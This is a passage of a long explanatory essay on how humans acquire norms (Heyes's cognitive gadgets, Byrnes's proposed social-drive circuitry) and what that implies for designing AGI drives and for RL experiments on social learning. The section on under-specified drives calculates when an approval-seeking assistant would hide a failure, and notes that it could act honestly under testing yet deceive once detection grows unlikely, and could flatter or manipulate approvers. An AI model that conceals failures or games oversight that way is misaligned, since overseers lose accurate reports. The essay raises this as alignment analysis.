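Cutting the number of learned switches from ten to five more than doubles an animal's offspring, but cutting the remaining five adds only about 3 percent. Genes for incorrect settings soon disappeared from the population, while many switches could still be set by learning. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, similarly found that selection tends to fix the elements that are hardest to learn, and that cultural inheritance can suppress or even reverse the genetic change.

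Heyes likewise argues that if children could learn norm psychology easily and reliably from other people, a mutation that saved them a little learning would have brought little benefit. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 3, because the easier norms are for a general learner to pick up, the less selection would have favored genes that help with learning them.

The philosophers Cameron Turner and Lachlan Walmsley used experiments on fruit flies to argue that Heyes had overlooked a possibility between instinct and gadget. In one such experiment, published in 2014, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens let flies learn where to lay their eggs from experience with quinine, which flies avoid. In some populations only smell reliably indicated which surface to avoid, and in others only colour did. After 40 generations, flies from the populations with reliable smells had become better at learning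 from smell and worse at learning from colour. Evolution had made them readier to learn from one kind of signal, which biologists call preparedness, rather than replacing learning with a fixed response.

Turner and Walmsley argue that such preparedness depends on how consistently one response is best, how reliable experience is, and how much harm mistakes do. To compare the first two, suppose sharing meat equally is right in a fraction f of human groups, and a child who follows adults' reactions gets the local rule right with probability q. She does better by learning than by inheriting a fixed rule of equal sharing if q is greater than f, as when q is 0.9 and f is 0.6. But if reactions have been a good guide for thousands of generations, selection should also have made children quicker to learn from them.

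In *Sinking In* (2020), Heyes, Chater and Dwyer accepted that Baldwinisation happens but argued that it mostly alters peripheral processes, such as perception, attention and motivation, rather than the central processes that draw inferences. One of their main examples is taste aversion. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water accompanied by lights and clicks. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, while rats that got electric shocks avoided the lights and clicks. Many psychologists concluded that animals have a special mechanism for learning about food and illness. Heyes and colleagues say that these effects have not held up over time.

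They say much the same about fear. Snakes attract attention, but a learned fear of snakes fades as quickly as a learned fear of flowers once nothing bad follows. Verbal instructions also change both fears equally easily. For language, they think evolution changed how people perceive and produce speech rather than adding innate grammar. For imitation, they think evolution increased social motivation, which made people watch others more closely.

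The fly results fit this reply reasonably well, because a keener response to smell could produce them without any change in how the flies learn. But the reply is less helpful for norms, because it protects only the claim about inference and counts motivation as peripheral. People could have evolved an inborn readiness to feel guilty, or a pleasure in punishing cheats, without any change in how they draw conclusions. Such motives would be norm-specific additions of the kind premise 4 rules out. Heyes has other arguments against them, such as the rarity of costly punishment when nobody is watching, but the research on fear and taste doesn't exclude them.

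In her 2018 book, Heyes gave another reason why genetic evolution might not have acted on gadgets. Distinctively human ways of thinking need to be "nimble", she wrote, because they track features of social life that change too fast for genetic evolution. Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast*, doubts that gadgets could change so quickly. People can alter a bow, see whether the arrow flies further, and copy the improvement. Ways of thinking are harder to inspect, and each is closely connected with the rest of the mind and body. Brown therefore thinks gadgets would evolve more like a forelimb than a bow.

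As Brown says, her argument does not refute Heyes, because the main evidence for gadgets does not concern speed. But it weakens this defence of premise 4. Particular norms about dress or marriage can change within a lifetime, but the general idea that some things are required may have stayed much the same for a very long time, and genes could have adapted to an idea that stable.

### Where the first enforcement came from

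Children today learn norms from people who already enforce them, but the first people to follow norms had no such teachers. If they needed an inherited mechanism to begin enforcing norms, their descendants may still have it, which would cast doubt on premise 1.

The simplest answer is that punishment is older than norms. Dominant chimpanzees punish others that steal their food, and laboratory rats and mice will work for a chance to fight. If the strong regularly attacked thieves, others would learn not to steal, and theft would become unusual. On Heyes's account of early enforcement, even onlookers would then react badly to theft because it was unfamiliar. This requires only the kit and a tendency towards aggression. But it explains rules that protect the strong better than rules that restrain them, and it relies on the doubtful assumption that unfamiliar behaviour generally makes people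 hostile.

The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* summarises a different account, held by supporters of shared intentionality. They think changes in climate forced *Homo heidelbergensis*, a human species of the Middle Pleistocene, to scavenge and hunt large animals in groups of two or three. Nobody could survive without partners, so everyone had reason to care whether others thought them good ones. The first sanction might then have been leaving someone out of the next hunt, which requires only a preference for better partners, not a rule or anger. But in this account people eventually inherit new cooperative motives and new ways of thinking about each other, so it can't show that the kit alone is sufficient.

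Birch looks for the origin of norms in toolmaking. A person who shapes a stone needs some sense of whether each blow is going right, and can check it against the result, so this standard doesn't depend on anyone enforcing it. A skilled maker can then apply the same standard to a learner's work and correct it. Birch suggests that people later extended this way of thinking from toolmaking to how they treat one another. This avoids the need for a first enforcer, but it leaves a large step unexplained. Knowing that a bad blow wastes a stone doesn't explain why people resent someone who takes more than his share, even if he does it skilfully.

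Heyes finds the idea attractive and suggests that explicit norm psychology may draw on practical skill as well as on reasoning and mindreading. Birch thinks people inherit this skill genetically, whereas Heyes thinks they learn it from others.

Ross Pain, another philosopher, uses stone tools to estimate when this happened. He thinks people could have made the earliest tools, more than two million years ago, without a rich understanding of norms. By about 600,000 years ago, toolmakers were thinning and finishing stone with hammers of antler, bone or wood. Pain argues that such a complex technique probably required explicit commentary between teacher and learner. He therefore places the first norm gadget in the Acheulean, a tool tradition that lasted from 1.7 million to 300,000 years ago, and thinks the gadget developed gradually. Heyes observes that such estimates depend on large assumptions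 about the mental abilities toolmaking requires.

Heyes is also unsure whether such an early date would favour a gadget or an instinct. An early date does make the comparison with literacy less reassuring. If a generation lasts 25 years, people have been writing for 200 to 240 generations, but a norm gadget that appeared even at the end of the Acheulean would be about 12,000 generations old. Genetic evolution would have had far more time to reduce how much children had to learn. Whether it did would still depend on how much a child gained by needing fewer lessons.

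## What a usable specification of innate drives would have to say

Even if children need nothing beyond the kit to become norm-followers, an engineer couldn't build it from Heyes's description. The description includes a greater sensitivity to social rewards, but doesn't specify which events count as social rewards, how a newborn's brain recognises them, or how much greater the sensitivity is. A programmer writing a reward function has to fill in these details, although a psychologist explaining human evolution can leave them for later.

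Byrnes has tried to fill them in for a few human drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in 2024, he looks for an explanation that reads like pseudocode (the steps of a program in plain language) and fits everyday behaviour, evolution and what neuroscientists know about the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, arguing that a learning machine can learn almost anything and the steering part determines what it learns.

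### Seven questions about a drive

Scientists understand the human liking for sweetness fairly well. Sugar on the tongue triggers it, and taste receptors detect the sugar. The reward is positive, and it is larger before a meal than after one. Children like stronger sweetness than adults do. Nobody else's reaction is needed, and the drive served people well when they grew up in places where sugar was scarce. To copy a social drive, a designer would need answers to the same questions:

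- What event triggers the reward?
- How does the system detect that event?
- Is the reward positive or negative, and how large is it?
- What switches the drive on and off?
- How does it change with age?
- Whose reactions count?
- What upbringing does it assume?

The table applies these questions to the three items in the kit that resemble drives. It leaves out associative learning and executive functions because they are capacities. For those, a designer mainly needs to know how much to add, and Heyes gives no amounts.

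| Question | Social tolerance | Social motivation | Attention to faces and voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Other people nearby | Approval, contingency or both | Face-like patterns and voices |
| Detection | Not stated | Not stated, and perhaps partly learned | Dark blobs arranged like a face; speech-like sounds |
| Sign and size | Less aggression, by an unstated amount | More reward, by an unstated amount | More looking and listening, by an unstated amount |
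| Switches | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Change with age | Not stated | Present from birth | Present from birth; Morton and Johnson found that following faces fades within about six weeks |
| Whose reactions count | Other humans in general | Not stated | Anyone with a face or a voice |
| Upbringing | Contact with many adults | Adults who reward what the group approves of | Adults who talk to the child and show it things |

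Heyes says the most about upbringing, as expected from a theory that explains norm-following mainly by culture, and the least about social motivation, which has to make a child care what others think. Approval is a better trigger for that motivation than contingency, which does not distinguish smiles from frowns, but approval is much harder to detect.

The missing switches also matter. Without something like the boredom of Triesch's simulated infant, an agent might do little except look for more smiles.

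### How a fixed circuit could respond to approval

A girl is delighted to hear from a classmate that the teacher loved her story. Something in her brain has turned a sentence into a reward. The reward from sugar is easy to explain, because genes can lay down a nerve from the tongue to the right part of the brainstem. But "She loved your story" sounds much like "She loved Ella's story", which might not please the girl at all. Her brain can treat the two sentences differently only by using what she knows about teachers, stories and herself, knowledge she acquired entirely after birth.

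Byrnes thinks the cortex starts from random settings and stores what it learns without labels. He imagines an entry as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". In another child the same knowledge would occupy different patterns, so genes cannot contain an instruction to deliver a reward whenever pattern 387294 becomes active. This difficulty is called the symbol grounding problem. Regions of the cortex do specialise, which might let a fixed circuit tell sights from sounds. But that would not help it tell praise for the girl from praise for Ella, because both would involve the same regions.

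In the 2022 post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes offered only examples of the kinds of algorithm that might solve the symbol-grounding problem. His answer has since become more specific. The abstract of the latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), lists its main components as visual heuristics in the superior colliculus (a part of the brainstem), supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that control attention and learning speed. The earlier text explains how such parts might work together.

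The specification starts with fixed circuits that detect people. They respond to crude signs, such as a face, a way of walking, a voice or a touch, and switch on a signal that roughly means "a person is here". These detectors make mistakes, just as an inborn spider detector would respond to some centipedes.

Byrnes then adds predictors, small circuits that learn which of the cortex's unlabelled patterns tend to come just before an innate reaction. Someone who has jumped at the sight of spiders will also feel a jolt at the words "there's a spider behind you", because a predictor has linked the idea of a spider to the jolt. In the same way, thinking of an absent friend can switch on the person signal.

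The hardest step is to detect what the other person feels. In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explained how the sight of a smile could come to trigger an innate pleasure signal:

1. The girl's cortex groups her own bodily feelings into concepts, one of which is pleasure.
2. She notices that pleasure and smiling go together, so the two concepts become linked.
3. While she attends to her own feelings, a predictor learns that the pleasure concept goes with the brainstem's pleasure signal.
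4. When she notices another person, her attention briefly leaves her own body. The other person's smile activates the smile concept, which weakly activates the pleasure concept, which makes the predictor send a weak pleasure signal.

At that moment the person signal is also on, so the fixed circuit can treat the pleasure as someone else's. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and does not have to involve imagining the other person's point of view.

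The arrangement works only if the predictor stops learning during the last step. Suppose the predictor multiplies the activity of the pleasure concept, c, by a learned weight w, and then compares the result with the pleasure s that the girl actually feels:

w ← w + ηc(s − wc)

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose w starts at 1, η is 0.2, and another person's smile activates the concept at c = 0.3 while the girl herself feels nothing (s = 0). Each smile then multiplies w by 0.982, so after 100 smiles w has fallen to 0.16. Her own pleasures would raise w again, but a predictor with more inputs would learn to distinguish her pleasures from other people's and stop responding to theirs. Byrnes avoids this by having the brainstem set η to zero whenever attention leaves the girl's own body.

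As described so far, the circuit responds to a person who is pleased about anything. Byrnes uses timing to explain how it picks out people who are pleased with *her*. He thinks the detectors respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face her or calls out to her. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about her, so a circuit that responds to people's feelings mostly at those moments will mostly respond to their feelings about her, although nothing in it represents "me". Such detectors may be very old, since a mouse in hiding needs to notice when a fox turns towards it.

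This solution is ingenious, but parts of it are still vague. One reader asked how a circuit that understands no words could tell that a call of "hey" was meant for the girl and not for someone behind her. Timing is also only a rough guide, because people look at one another while laughing at something else. Byrnes himself cites the normal social intuitions of people born blind, who never see a smile or a glance, as a reason to doubt that people are born with responses to particular facial expressions. If he is right, voices and touch must be enough on their own.

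### Four rewards from one circuit

The sight of a pleased person is not always welcome. Byrnes therefore adds a friend-or-enemy variable, which is positive for people one feels are on one's side and negative for people one hates. He also gives a role to physiological arousal, the body's momentary state of alertness, which he takes as a sign of how much is at stake with a particular person. He draws the circuit as diagrams, but a simplified version would be:

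reward = F × A × P

F is the friend-or-enemy variable, A is arousal, and P is how pleased the other person seems. Suppose a man's neighbour and boss are both friendly (F = 0.8) and seem fairly pleased (P = 0.5). If his arousal is low with the neighbour (A = 0.2) and high with the boss (A = 0.8), the neighbour's pleasure is worth F × A × P = 0.08 to him and the boss's is worth 0.32. The pleasure of an equally pleased rival with F = −0.6 and A = 0.8 is worth −0.24.

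*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides the circuit's output into four rewards, depending on the sign of F and whether the other person is thinking about oneself.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want her to be happy | Approval Reward: I want her to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want him to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with him |

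Byrnes proposes a single mechanism for both sympathy and approval, and the two names describe the situations in which it typically fires. One mechanism is simpler than two, but some people are kind without caring much about praise, and others are the reverse. Byrnes explains the difference by when the circuit tends to fire. A woman who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of her rewards while people are thinking about her, so she will mainly learn to seek approval. He infers that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He had not checked this prediction, but personality researchers could test it.

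He has also changed his mind about whose approval matters. He used to think that the more people like or admire someone, the more they want that person's approval. He now thinks this desire depends on how high the stakes feel, provided they do not see the other person as an enemy. For example, his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly noticed when a four-year-old idolised him.

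Byrnes leaves the friend-or-enemy variable largely unexplained. He suggests that people become friends partly by being present when good things happen, such as by giving food to someone who is hungry, and that many other innate circuits probably contribute.

### From approval to norms, without a norm instinct

Approval Reward gives a child a reason to follow whatever norms the people who matter to her hold. If her friends admire baggy jeans, she will want them too. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, which is hard to explain if children simply absorb the most common behaviour around them.

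The proposal may also explain why the Victorian girl's habit of standing might outlast the smiles that taught it. Byrnes thinks thought alone can produce a reward, positive or negative. He argues that fear of spiders must work this way, because otherwise anyone who saw a large one could feel better by closing their eyes. The predictors sit between the cortex and the reward signal, so believing that a spider is near produces real aversion, and the idea of disapproval can too. A girl who imagines how her mother would feel about her slouching in a chair immediately receives a small punishment. Byrnes thinks people imagine how others see them perhaps thousands of times a day, and that pride develops from this habit.

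Up to this point, Byrnes and Heyes agree about a good deal. Both think culture supplies the content of norms and children acquire it through general learning. Neither thinks children inherit any norms, a store for rules, or a mechanism that infers rules from behaviour. Byrnes also argues that status could not be an innate goal, because it is too abstract for a fixed circuit to detect.

Byrnes builds in much more than Heyes does. His child inherits detectors for people and for being looked at, a variable that reverses the value of other people's feelings, and a switch that turns attention and learning away from her own body. He also expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love and the wish to be feared, among others. Heyes explains a child's distress at someone else's tears more simply, as a learned association. Byrnes would expect that association to fade, because a learned desire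 lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, and other people's tears often come without harm to the child. The two theories could be tested against each other mainly on this point. If young children's sympathy weakened after repeated exposure to distress that never affected them, Heyes's account would gain support.

They may disagree less about evolution. Byrnes thinks something like the sympathetic half of his circuit could exist even in rodents. In experiments by Inbal Bartal and colleagues, rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that simpler explanations are possible, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat. If the circuit is that old, Heyes's list of human differences could leave it out and still be accurate, but an engineer would still have to build it.

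### Which parts of the brain are guesses

Byrnes is most confident about the detectors and predictors, less so about the reading of other people's feelings, and least about the particular rewards, which he calls "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified most of the neuron groups that his account needs:

- He guesses that the person signal comes from one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus.
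- He expects the friend-or-enemy variable to consist of two groups that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He does not know where they are, though he thinks the medial hypothalamus is likely.
- The signal that another person seems pleased might be one cell group, two, or only a step in a calculation.
- The predictors might lie in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens. Those that read other people's feelings might lie in the prefrontal or cingulate cortex.
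- The signals that shift attention away from one's own body might use acetylcholine, serotonin or several systems together.

The evidence for arousal is stronger. Arousal depends heavily on the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in humans whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. Byrnes still simplifies it, because multiplying three numbers does not capture his own observation that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

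Researchers could look for the person signal by finding a face detector in the brainstem and tracing where its output goes. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and Byrnes expects one within years. But for an AGI's designers, where the neurons are matters less than whether the algorithm would work, and they could test that in a simulation without waiting for the neuroscience.

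### How approval could start enforcement

A reader of Byrnes's 2025 posts accepted that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but doubted that it explains why they enforce them. If everyone knows that people who value honesty punish liars, someone can show that they value honesty by punishing a liar. But if nobody had ever seen a liar punished, nobody would take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty or expect approval for it, so approval could keep enforcement going but couldn't start it. Sympathy for victims might start it where someone gets hurt, but people also punish harmless offences such as bad dress.

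Byrnes replied with a two-step account. In the first step, hostility arises from ordinary conflicts of interest, with no norm involved. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Over time everyone learns that people get angry at anyone who does something they dislike.

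In the second step, people use that knowledge. Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol cares about honesty too, and Carol enjoys the thought of Doris's approval. The same reasoning applies to a taste for baggy jeans, because it depends only on what Doris likes.

The reader found this plausible, provided there is an explanation of how the friend-or-enemy variable changes. That is a large gap, since Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how frustration turns a sister into an enemy. Still, the reply has one advantage over Heyes's explanation of early enforcement, which relies on the doubtful assumption that unfamiliar behaviour makes people hostile. The reply assumes only that being thwarted does, which is much easier to believe.

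Designers would also have to choose whether to include Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward. Byrnes would leave both out of an AGI, perhaps by fixing F at a positive value. By his own account, this would remove the anger from which human enforcement grew. He thinks this is acceptable because an AGI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. Such an AGI would be an unusual norm-follower, since it would protect people without wanting wrongdoers to suffer.

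### Failures of an under-specified drive

A designer who specified only "seek approval" would leave several of the seven questions unanswered, and an agent could satisfy the drive in ways nobody wanted.

If the trigger is a sign of approval, the agent may produce the sign by flattery or deceit. Suppose an assistant has failed at a task. Admitting this earns it a little approval for honesty, worth 0.2. Hiding it earns 1 if nobody notices and −10 if somebody does. If people notice with probability p, hiding is worth:

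(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

Hiding therefore beats admitting whenever p is below about 7 percent. With the same reward function, an assistant will own up if people catch it one time in ten, but not if they catch it one time in a hundred. So an agent could behave honestly throughout its testing and stop as it became more skilled. Deployed language models already flatter their users, even though they have none of Byrnes's circuitry.

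Making the penalty larger only moves the threshold. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes adds that appearing honest may be easier to learn than honesty. An agent that wins a person's approval may or may not have been honest, so approval is the more regular pattern, and a learner will find it first. Rewarding long-run approval instead of immediate approval could be worse, because a very capable agent might then try to change what people are able to approve of.

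A specification must also say whose reactions count, because an agent that wants approval from the people around it will learn ruthlessness from ruthless people as readily as it learns honesty from honest ones. Parents can't do much when their teenagers admire the wrong crowd, but Byrnes points out that designers could use ordinary face and voice recognition to decide whose approval the agent values. That would give great influence to whoever makes the choice, and it wouldn't control which of the chosen people's wishes the agent notices. If its supervisors praise honesty in meetings but smile most at finished work, the agent may learn mainly to finish work.

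The drive might also fail to respond to humans at all. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which a person's sympathy for someone can fail:

- He doesn't pay attention to her.
- He notices her without registering her as a person, perhaps because he sees only a deformity.
- He sees her as an enemy.
- He sees her as unimportant.
- He believes she is doing well when she isn't.

Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, so it also gives people a motive to avoid feeling sympathy. The easiest way is to look away, and people who work with the traumatised sometimes burn out and leave. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward helps keep others from looking away, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

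The fourth item is especially worrying for an AGI. In Byrnes's circuit, the reward scales with arousal (A), which depends partly on how much the other person can affect one's life. This is why a boss matters more than a neighbour. A machine much more powerful than any human might find that no human could affect it much. A would then be close to zero for every human, and so would the reward from anyone's happiness or approval, even if the machine regarded every human as a friend. Other AIs might be the only ones whose opinions still felt important. A designer who knew about this problem could prevent it by setting A to a fixed level for humans instead of copying how people's brains set it.

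Detectors can also err in the opposite direction. People feel for cartoon characters, and an AGI that did the same might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans, and animals would benefit indirectly because humans care about them.

### Byrnes's reservations

Byrnes does not recommend copying human social instincts unchanged. They developed in creatures with human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed, and the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine. He also does not think Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward would be safe alone. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might conclude that people would feel best permanently drugged, whether or not they agreed. He thinks Approval Reward would counter this, because it leads people to respect others' wishes and to take pride in being decent.

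Byrnes's main doubt is whether that pride would survive a great imbalance of power. He writes a dialogue with himself in which a pessimist argues that approval keeps people honest only because they can always imagine getting caught, and a superintelligent machine might have no reason to imagine that. An optimist answers that people also care how they would look to a religious figure or a cartoon character, whom they cannot deceive or manipulate. Byrnes concludes that motives this robust are possible but "not automatic". The cartoon example shows that people can care about an imaginary audience, but not that they would go on caring if no real audience had any power over them, and history offers few cases to check.

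He is also unsure how to ground the emotions. An AGI could have humanlike feelings of its own and read other people's through them, as in the smile example. Without spite, it might then be worse at recognising spite in others, so he has considered including unpleasant emotions at very low levels or only during training. Alternatively, the AGI could watch a lot of video and form its own concepts of human emotions, which programmers would then find and label. He leans towards labelling, but it is unclear when the programmers should stop. If they keep labelling what is honest, new technology will eventually create cases where the labels no longer match what they meant by honesty. If they stop, the concepts they labelled will change meaning as the AGI keeps learning.

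The upbringing he has in mind is simple by comparison. The AGI could develop Sympathy Reward from video of people, but Approval Reward needs live people who react to the AGI. It would therefore also solve problems for people in conversation and hear "great!" when it succeeded.

Byrnes puts more hope in a different route to honesty. A man who loves wine for its taste tends to admire other wine lovers and then to take pride in being one. Similarly, an AGI that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire honest, clear thinkers and take pride in being one. It could then advise people about the dangers of advanced AI even when they did not want to hear it. Byrnes expects this plan to fail, but he calls it his favourite because he finds the others worse.

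### Maternal instincts and built-in deference

Geoffrey Hinton has also proposed giving machines something like innate drives. At a conference in August 2025, he argued that designers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

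Yann LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing view. He wants an architecture in which a machine can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. The most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside simpler ones such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts.

| Question | Approval Reward (Byrnes) | Maternal instincts (Hinton) | Empathy and deference (LeCun) |
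|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person seems pleased with the agent | Presumably human need or distress | Human instructions and predicted harm |
| Detection | Person detectors and learned predictors | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sign and size | Sign from friend or enemy; size from arousal | Positive and strong, by an unstated amount | A limit on actions more than a reward |
| Switches | Attention to a person; enemy status | Not stated | Always on |
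| Change with age | Not stated | Not stated | Fixed |
| Whose reactions count | People who feel important and are not enemies | All humans, in the place of the baby | Humans, with no rule for conflicts between them |
| Upbringing | Video, then conversation with chosen people | Not stated | Not stated |

Hinton's proposal leaves the most questions unanswered, though he offered it as a research goal, not a design. It avoids one weakness of Approval Reward. A mother cares for a baby who cannot judge her, so her care does not depend on the baby's power. But a caring parent doesn't always defer to the child. A good mother takes scissors away from a toddler however loudly he objects, and a machine with the same instinct might override adults' objections too. Byrnes doubts that love needs special treatment in an AGI, because he thinks the engineering would be much the same as for Sympathy and Approval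 Reward.

LeCun's deference would handle the scissors example, since the machine would have to give them back. He has also described more of the mechanism than Hinton has. In a 2022 position paper he proposed a fixed module that measures how bad a situation is and a trainable one that learns to predict the first one's output, which is close to Byrnes's division between innate circuits and predictors. But a guardrail against harming people depends on recognising people and harm in a world model that the machine has learned. LeCun can hardwire the guardrail, but to connect it to those concepts he would have to solve the same grounding problem that led Byrnes to consider eye contact and smiles.

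## Artificial agents given a few social ingredients

Byrnes, Hinton and LeCun have described drives they want future machines to have. Other researchers have built much simpler agents with a few social ingredients, then removed the ingredients one at a time, which nobody can do with a child. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and training adjusts it to earn more reward.

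### Learning to copy an expert

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) borrowed directly from Heyes. They treated the ability to learn from others as a cognitive gadget and looked for a minimal "starter kit" from which an agent could acquire it.

The agent moves around a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it visits in the right order and loses one for each mistake. The landscape and the order change between episodes, so the agent cannot memorise a route. With n spheres, its chance of guessing a correct order is 2 ÷ (n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. A scripted character, the expert, knows the order and walks the route. The agent gets no reward for staying near the expert or copying it.

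One ingredient is an "attention loss". In machine learning, a loss is a measure of error that training reduces. This one measures how badly the agent predicts where the expert is, so reducing it makes the network keep track of the expert.

| Ingredient | What the programmers supplied | Closest item in the human kit | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A network that carries information from one moment to the next | Larger memory | A score of zero |
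| Attention loss | Training in predicting the expert's position | Attention to faces and voices | A score of zero |
| Expert | A character that demonstrates the order | None, though social tolerance gives children access to such people | A score of zero |
| Dropout | An expert that disappears and returns at random | None | The agent follows the expert but cannot continue alone |
| Varied worlds | Tasks that get harder as the agent improves | None | Much weaker copying in complex worlds |

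Only memory and the attention loss are part of the agent. The other three ingredients are conditions it is trained in. An agent with little built in and a rich environment to learn from fits Heyes's account well.

To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used this score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) ÷ E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) ÷ E

E is the expert's score. The agent scores A_full when the expert stays throughout, A_half when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo when it is alone. If the expert scores 20, an agent that can only follow might score 20, 10 and 0, which gives a CT of 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route might score 20, 20 and 0, which gives a CT of 1.

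In a small, simple world, the agent first wandered, then learned to follow the expert (a CT of about 0.75) and then to remember (close to 1). After that, CT fell towards zero while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to do this, so copying was a step towards solving the problem independently. When the worlds kept getting harder, the agent continued to rely on the expert.

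The best agent also learned from people. According to an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), it reached a CT of 0.85 on new four-sphere tasks in open worlds when the demonstrations were recordings of a human player. In another test, the agent could follow each correct order in either direction. Whenever it completed a correct circuit in 1,000 trials, it went in the direction the expert had shown, so it was copying the expert's route and not just becoming more active when it had company.

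The agent copied mistakes just as readily. If the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and continued after the expert had left, although this lost it points. The agent's network had stopped changing when training ended, so the lost points could not weaken the habit. Its persistence resembles unwatched compliance but is easier to explain than that of the Victorian girl who stands up for adults, because she goes on learning. Bhoopchand and colleagues think the agent copied mistakes because it had met only near-perfect experts, and suggest training it with unreliable ones so that it learns whom to copy.

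The agent also had help that isn't obvious from the term "attention loss". Its sensors labelled every object they detected, including other characters, so it never had to learn what a person looks like. During training, the loss compared its guesses with the expert's true position, which the program knew exactly. A newborn, by contrast, has at best a crude tendency to turn towards faces. Bhoopchand and colleagues think the loss might be unnecessary in a simpler environment or with a stronger learning algorithm. They also give a "qualified 'no'" on whether their recipe would be enough for other kinds of task, since it assumes, for example, that the rewarding order stays the same throughout an episode and that every mistake can be reversed.

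This agent has nothing like social motivation. It copies because copying leads to points, so a learner need not enjoy company or approval to become a good imitator. This supports Heyes's decision to leave imitation off her list. But the agent has learned something more like how to open a puzzle box. The order of the spheres is not a norm, because no other character minds if the agent gets it wrong.

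### Why watching an expert may teach nothing

An agent can spend a long time among experts without learning from them. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an earlier, two-dimensional version of the task, with three identical tiles and a penalty of 1.5 points for each mistake. The experts had already mastered the task and had no incentive to teach. Every agent turned from red to blue as it earned rewards, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

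Novices with an ordinary learning algorithm failed in every run. They touched one tile, collected the point that the first tile always brings, and stopped. The reason lies in how such algorithms learn. In simplified form, the update is:

change in the network = R × (the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely)

R is the reward that follows. If a novice watches an expert unlock a door but gets no reward itself, R is zero, so the change is also zero and the novice learns nothing from watching.

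Ndousse and colleagues solved this by also training the network to predict what it would see next. When an expert does something unfamiliar, the prediction is wrong, and the error changes the network even without a reward. The prediction task isn't specific to other agents, but predicting a scene well requires representing what the agents in it do.

With this addition, most runs ended with novices that outscored the experts, although some still failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert lost points making the mistakes needed to find the order, then followed the expert. Agents with the prediction task but no experts never solved the problem, so the experts were necessary. Prediction worked better than learning to reproduce the current scene, but it wasn't necessary, since novices given that task instead also learned from the experts. The ordinary novices lacked a task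 that kept training the network when no reward came.

The novices also followed new experts, and did well, when Ndousse and colleagues moved them to a maze. Agents trained only to imitate recorded behaviour did worse than the original experts in all three new environments. But novices that always trained with others became worse at working alone. Making 75 percent of the episodes solo fixed this, and the resulting agent did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. Like Bhoopchand's disappearing expert, this schedule made the agent keep what it had learned from others.

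When mistakes carried no penalty, agents no longer benefited from company, because they learned by trial and error and did not come to rely on experts. Learning from others is most valuable when finding out for oneself is harmful, as with the poisonous mushroom.

Prediction is an even more general ingredient than the attention loss, so this experiment supports Heyes's preference for general mechanisms. Her list of human additions omits learning about one's surroundings without reward, presumably because other animals do it too. But Ndousse's novices failed to learn from the experts until they were given a prediction task that made them learn this way, so artificial agents may need that ability added.

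### How a pointless rule helps a useful one

Norm learning depends on how other agents react. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world where eight agents gather berries worth four points each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only one point to that agent. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the drop.

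Agents could also zap one another with a beam. Normally, the agent that zapped lost 20 points and its target lost 35. The experimenters then made some berries taboo. Eating one marked an agent with a colour that the others could see but it could not, and any agent that zapped a marked one made a net gain of 15 points.

Köster and colleagues compared a world without taboos, one with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and one with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents earned more reward with the poisonous-berry taboo than with none, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They earned the most with both taboos.

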